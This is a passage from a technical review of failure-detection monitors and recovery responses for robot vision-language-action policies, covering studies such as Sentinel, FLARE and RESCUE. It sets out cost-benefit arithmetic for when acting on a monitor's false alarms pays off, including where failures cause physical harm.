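VLS raised average success on LIBERO-PRO from 23.7% to 36.8%. If 6–21% of successes were unsafe both with and without steering, as for ManiGuard's trained policies, unsafe successes would rise from 1.4–5.0% of all runs to 2.2–7.7%. Total harm could still fall, because the additional successes replace failures, and failed runs in SafeManip broke more rules per opportunity than successful ones. The published success rates don't show whether total harm rose or fell.

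Whether steering a robot towards success reduces damage depends largely on how the robot fails without steering. Steering probably prevents some damage if the robot usually knocks things over, but it gives the robot more chances to cause damage if it usually misses the object or does nothing. Training similarly gave π0 and SmolVLA more chances to cause damage in ManiGuard.

The verifier can miss the same harm as the success test. In the coffee-can task, SEAL's VLM could approve a motion that sent the bottle to the floor, because it checks only the target object. FOREWARN could reject the motion only if the world model predicted the fall and the narration included it.

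LIBERO ends an episode once the task succeeds, so it also doesn't record harm that happens afterwards, such as an orange rolling off the table after landing on the plate.

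## When acting on an alarm is worth it (RESCUE)

An alarm helps only if the robot's response turns out better than carrying on. Stopping a run that was going to fail may save time or prevent damage, but stopping one that was going to succeed wastes work and may cause a spill. Researchers have usually tested monitors by how many failures they catch and how soon, without testing the robot's response.

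### Sentinel's fast and slow checks

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor that combines two detectors because policies fail in different ways. Some behave erratically, for example by switching back and forth between two routes round an obstacle. Others consistently do the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place or standing still.

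The fast detector, STAC, compares successive plans, much as EVE's trigger does. In one simulated task, two robots fold down the lids of a box. Their policy plans 16 actions, executes four and plans again, so the old and new plans overlap for 12 actions. Two single plans may differ by chance, so STAC samples 32 plans each time and measures the statistical distance D between the old set and the new set over the overlap. It adds up these distances from the start of the run:

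η = Σ D(old plans, new plans)

STAC raises an alarm when η exceeds the 95th percentile of the final scores from successful runs. By the reasoning behind conformal prediction, at most about 5% of similar successful runs should then cause a false alarm.

The slow detector is a VLM, usually GPT-4o, which receives the video so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. It writes its own questions about the scene, answers them and decides whether the robot is failing. When GPT-4o received a single image instead of a video, it classified every run of the box task as a failure. Replies took 14 seconds on average, a delay Agia and colleagues accept because a robot that is only failing to make progress doesn't need to be stopped at once.

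The table shows results for the box task, where most failures were erratic, and for 20 runs in which a real robot pushed a chair under a table.

| Detector | Box: failures caught | Box: false alarms | Chair: failures caught | Chair: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% | 6% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 9% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sentinel (both) | 100% | 13% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

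In simulated tests where most failures were of the consistent kind, STAC alone caught 44% of failures and Sentinel, which combines STAC with a VLM, caught 93%. But Sentinel stops the robot if either detector raises an alarm, so their false alarms add up too. With the chair, adding STAC to the VLM caught one more failure and stopped one more good run. The VLM alone and Sentinel were each right in 19 of 20 runs, so which is better depends on whether a missed failure or a needless stop does more harm.

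A VLM may not be the best detector. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, compared Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM with no extra training, with a small network trained on a VLA's internal states during past successes and failures. The VLM reached 71.2% balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) and took 2.3 seconds per check. The small network reached 84.3% and took a thousandth of a second. The VLM was at some disadvantage because a single "failure" verdict counted as a failure verdict for the whole run.

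### Supervisors that also propose a correction

Newer VLM supervisors can also correct the actions they flag. In *FPC-VLA* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), the robot queries a 7-billion-parameter VLM only when the policy is about to open or close the gripper. The VLM answers "Yes", or "No" followed by a correction such as moving down a lot and left a little. The program then adds this correction to the action. Each query takes about 1.8 seconds, but a task needs at most three queries.

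Most of the benefit comes from the corrections. Averaged over two simulated and two real tasks, success was 74.4% without the supervisor, 75.4% when it judged the gripper's actions but proposed no corrections, and 82.1% with corrections. When Yang and colleagues disturbed the arm's motion at random, success fell by 16 points with the supervisor and 23.6 points without it, each measured from the same version's undisturbed score. They report the drop without the supervisor as 31.3 points, which overstates the supervisor's advantage because they measured it from the full system's score.

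FPC-VLA's training examples come largely from successful recordings. The program takes images from just before the gripper closes and labels them with the movement still needed, so the VLM learns where a demonstrator would have closed the gripper but little about danger. The VLM also cannot respond if an object slips after the grasp, because nothing triggers a query then.

*FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that have already changed the scene, such as a toppled cup. Its VLM monitor switches the robot to a separately trained skill, such as "reset the cup", and returns it to the task once the cup is upright. On four simulated tasks, these resets raised average success from 70% to 73.5%. When a person, rather than the VLM, chose the resets, success reached 80.5%. Even after a correct alarm, the reset itself often failed. In separate tests, the robot reset a coffee machine's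 lid in 84% of attempts but a coffee pod in only 24%.

### Replaying the same moment with different responses

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that even perfect failure prediction would raise software agents' success rates by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because correcting an agent partway through a task also has drawbacks.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this for robot policies at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They ran a policy in simulation and saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy each time it was due to generate a new action chunk. They then went back to each saved state and tried two responses, several times each:

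- Continue: the policy carries on as before.
- Recover: the arm freezes for eight steps. If its last command was to close the gripper, it moves down for six steps and opens the gripper for four. It then backs away, waits briefly and hands control back to the policy.

Small random errors in the arm's movements make the repeated runs, or branches, turn out differently. Every branch has to finish by the original deadline of 220 steps. Nobody could do this experiment on a real robot, because it requires recreating a dropped object's fall exactly.

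The recoverability horizon is the latest saved moment t at which

max over responses a of P(success in the remaining time | state at t, a) ≥ 0.5

The estimate of P is deliberately cautious. With four branches, a moment counts as recoverable only if at least three succeed. Moments near the borderline get 16 branches. The horizon depends on the available responses as much as on the robot's state, so a better recovery skill can move it later.

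The experiment tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 over 1,562 ordinary episodes, of which 262 failed, and 128,340 branches. The table shows how many failures had at least one recoverable moment under each response. For the last two rows, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened the policy by adding noise to its actions.

| Policy and benchmark | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by the script |
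|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with noise, LIBERO-Spatial | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with more noise, LIBERO-Spatial | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, one response or the other could recover 34 of the 66 failures. Backing away probably helps a policy that keeps repeating the same unsuccessful motion. When the researchers removed the random errors from the branches, continuing rescued none of the 61 failures they could check, but the script still made 31 recoverable.

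The script made things worse for the weakened policies. Their failures were largely due to chance, so trying again with different noise often worked, while the script took 20 to 30 steps and released whatever the arm was holding. Some policies also correct their own mistakes. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), π0.5 recovered unaided from 31% of the mistakes where recovery was possible, and a monitor that stopped it at every mistake would prevent those recoveries. SmolVLA recovered from only 3% of such mistakes.

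Alarms also tended to come late. In the 14 failures that OpenVLA-OFT could have recovered from by continuing, the median horizon was step 44. One monitor, which counts the time since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre, raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

None of the monitors in this study is a VLM. Besides the one just described, they rely on how jerky the commanded actions are, how much repeated samples from the policy disagree, or what a small trained network infers from the policy's internal state.

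### How many false alarms a robot can afford

Suppose that the response to every alarm is to stop, reset the scene and start again. Let p be the share of runs that would fail, S the average saving per failing run from stopping early, and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting on the alarms then breaks even with never intervening when the share of good runs that the monitor stops is

f* = p/(1 − p) × S/F

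In an invented example, 10% of runs fail, early stopping saves 0.25 of a reset per failing run, and a false alarm wastes 1.2 resets. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 fail, and stopping them early saves 25 resets. False alarms on about 21 of the 900 good runs (2.3%) would cancel that saving.

In *RESCUE*, the two quantities are

S = d · c · (T_f − t_d)

F = 1 + c · (t_fa − T_s) + C

Here d is the share of failures that the monitor catches, c is the cost of one step, T_f is the length of a failed run and t_d is the time of the alarm. A false alarm costs one reset plus C, the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor. The middle term of F subtracts the steps that the interrupted run no longer takes between t_fa, the time of the false alarm, and T_s, when the run would have succeeded. The researchers set c so that a typical successful run costs a tenth of a reset.

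Even with an ideal detector, which recognises every failure at the first step, acting on alarms is worth it only if false alarms occur in no more than 2.8% to 3.3% of good runs with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5. For the monitor that counts time without movement, the limits are 1.0% with OpenVLA-OFT and 0.45% with π0.5, because it misses some failures and catches the others late. It stopped 7.25% and 7.04% of the good runs, respectively.

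None of the 15 comparisons between a real monitor and never intervening established that acting on the alarms lowered the cost. The usual measures of accuracy and timing had favoured the same monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts. One reason for the disagreement is that every failure lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counts elapsed time separates failures from successes perfectly without detecting anything about the robot.

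The formula also applies to VLMs. GPT-4o's 9% false-alarm rate on Sentinel's box task would be far too high in the invented example, though a third of the runs in that task failed, which raises the acceptable rate. GPT-4o raised no false alarms in the chair task, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because a monitor that stops a quarter of all good runs would still have about a 6% chance of stopping none out of ten. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 2.3%, a developer would need about 129 successful runs without a false alarm. Park and colleagues averaged their accuracy figures over settings that aim for false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs, so those settings would rarely suit a robot that resets after each alarm.

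Acting on alarms is more worthwhile when failures are common or the response has a low cost. In *RESCUE*, the trained network lowered the cost in three of six tests on the weakened policies, although the 15 comparisons, which use wider error margins, don't confirm this. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the excess cost of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13 but didn't establish a net benefit for OpenVLA-OFT or π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus.

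Other studies found clearer gains from responses that don't end the run, again with monitors that are not VLMs. In *VLA-Corrector* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a small network detects trouble and adds a short recovery instruction to the policy's prompt. This raised success on LIBERO from 70.9% to 80.2%. Some of that gain may come from extra time, because each recovery could take up to 100 actions, which don't seem to count towards the 280-step limit.

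*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares what the cameras record with what a world model predicted for the robot's actions, and rewrites the rest of the action chunk when the two diverge. On household tasks where the policy usually fails, replanning on a fixed schedule gave 27.6% success. Using this comparison to time the replanning gave 31.5% with almost the same number of calls to the policy, and further additions raised success to 36.1%.

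### When a failure can hurt someone

All 262 failures in *RESCUE* were timeouts, so a missed failure cost only time. A real robot may also break something or injure someone. Suppose that a share h of failures does harm worth D resets, and that the alarm comes early enough to prevent a share q of this harm. The saving per failing run rises to

S + q · h · D

The cost of a false alarm rises too, because the robot has to try again and the new attempts may do harm. It becomes

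F + p · h · D / (1 − p)

The table extends the invented example, with 10% of runs failing and the alarm preventing half of the harm.

| Consequence of failure | Saving per failing run | Cost of a false alarm | False alarms affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time only | 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.3% |
| 1 failure in 10 breaks something worth 20 resets | 1.25 | 1.42 | 9.8% |
| 1 failure in 100 injures someone, valued at 10,000 resets | 50.25 | 12.3 | 45% |

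Putting a number on an injury is uncomfortable, but the larger the number, the less the result depends on it. As D increases, the highest false-alarm rate at which acting on alarms is still worthwhile approaches q, which is 50% here. If only harm matters, acting on alarms is therefore worthwhile when the share of harm the monitor prevents is larger than the share of good runs it interrupts. The finding that no monitor was worth acting on applies to robots whose failures waste time, so it doesn't justify leaving out a monitor that prevents injuries.

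A late alarm loses most of this advantage. If the alarm prevents only a tenth of the injuries, the acceptable rate in the last row falls from 45% to 9%. Li and colleagues note that, for defences in general, a correct decision can come too late to matter and physical harm may be irreversible. Slow VLMs are especially likely to be late, and the small ones tested on mobile robots seldom gave a well-timed warning.

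Counting harm also changes which alarms are false. *RESCUE* treats an alarm as false if the run would have succeeded without it, even if that success would have been unsafe. An alarm that stopped the arm just before it knocked over a bottle could therefore be counted as false.

### Stopping while holding or pouring

The calculation so far assumes that stopping does no harm. *RESCUE* also assumes this, because it calculated the penalty for a stop and reset instead of simulating one, and counted one reset whatever the arm was holding.

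An arm holding a block above an empty table can usually freeze safely, but if it freezes while pouring from a kettle, the water keeps running out. If the arm is pressing on someone's hand, freezing may keep the pressure on. Letting go can be just as bad. The recovery script in *RESCUE* lowers the arm for a fixed time and opens the gripper without checking what is underneath, which suits a block over a table but not a full mug over the table's edge.

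Unsafe stops can cancel the benefit of a monitor. In the example with breakable objects, suppose the monitor stops every failing run, and one stop in 20 breaks something worth 20 resets. Each stop then adds an average loss of one reset. The saving per failing run falls from 1.25 resets to 0.25, the loss per false alarm rises from 1.42 to 2.42, and the highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor still breaks even drops from 9.8% to 1.1%.

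The response should therefore depend on what the robot is doing. Even a slow VLM could help by choosing the safe response ahead of time, such as tilting the kettle back if the robot is pouring or setting the mug down if it is carrying it. A faster monitor would then trigger that response. FLARE's VLM already chooses among trained recovery skills, but only after something has gone wrong. *Recova* (2026) describes an agent that also checks whether the scene is workable again before the robot resumes, and asks for a human demonstration when it has no suitable recovery. The robot still needs a safe way to wait for that demonstration, since the kettle may be tilted when it asks for help.

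CheckVLA avoids the stop by having the arm continue with the next few actions of the old plan while the policy computes new ones, then switch to the new ones. This prevents a sudden halt with a full cup, but the robot continues a motion that the monitor has just flagged. Continuing may be better than stopping when the arm has drifted slightly off course, but not when it is moving towards a person.
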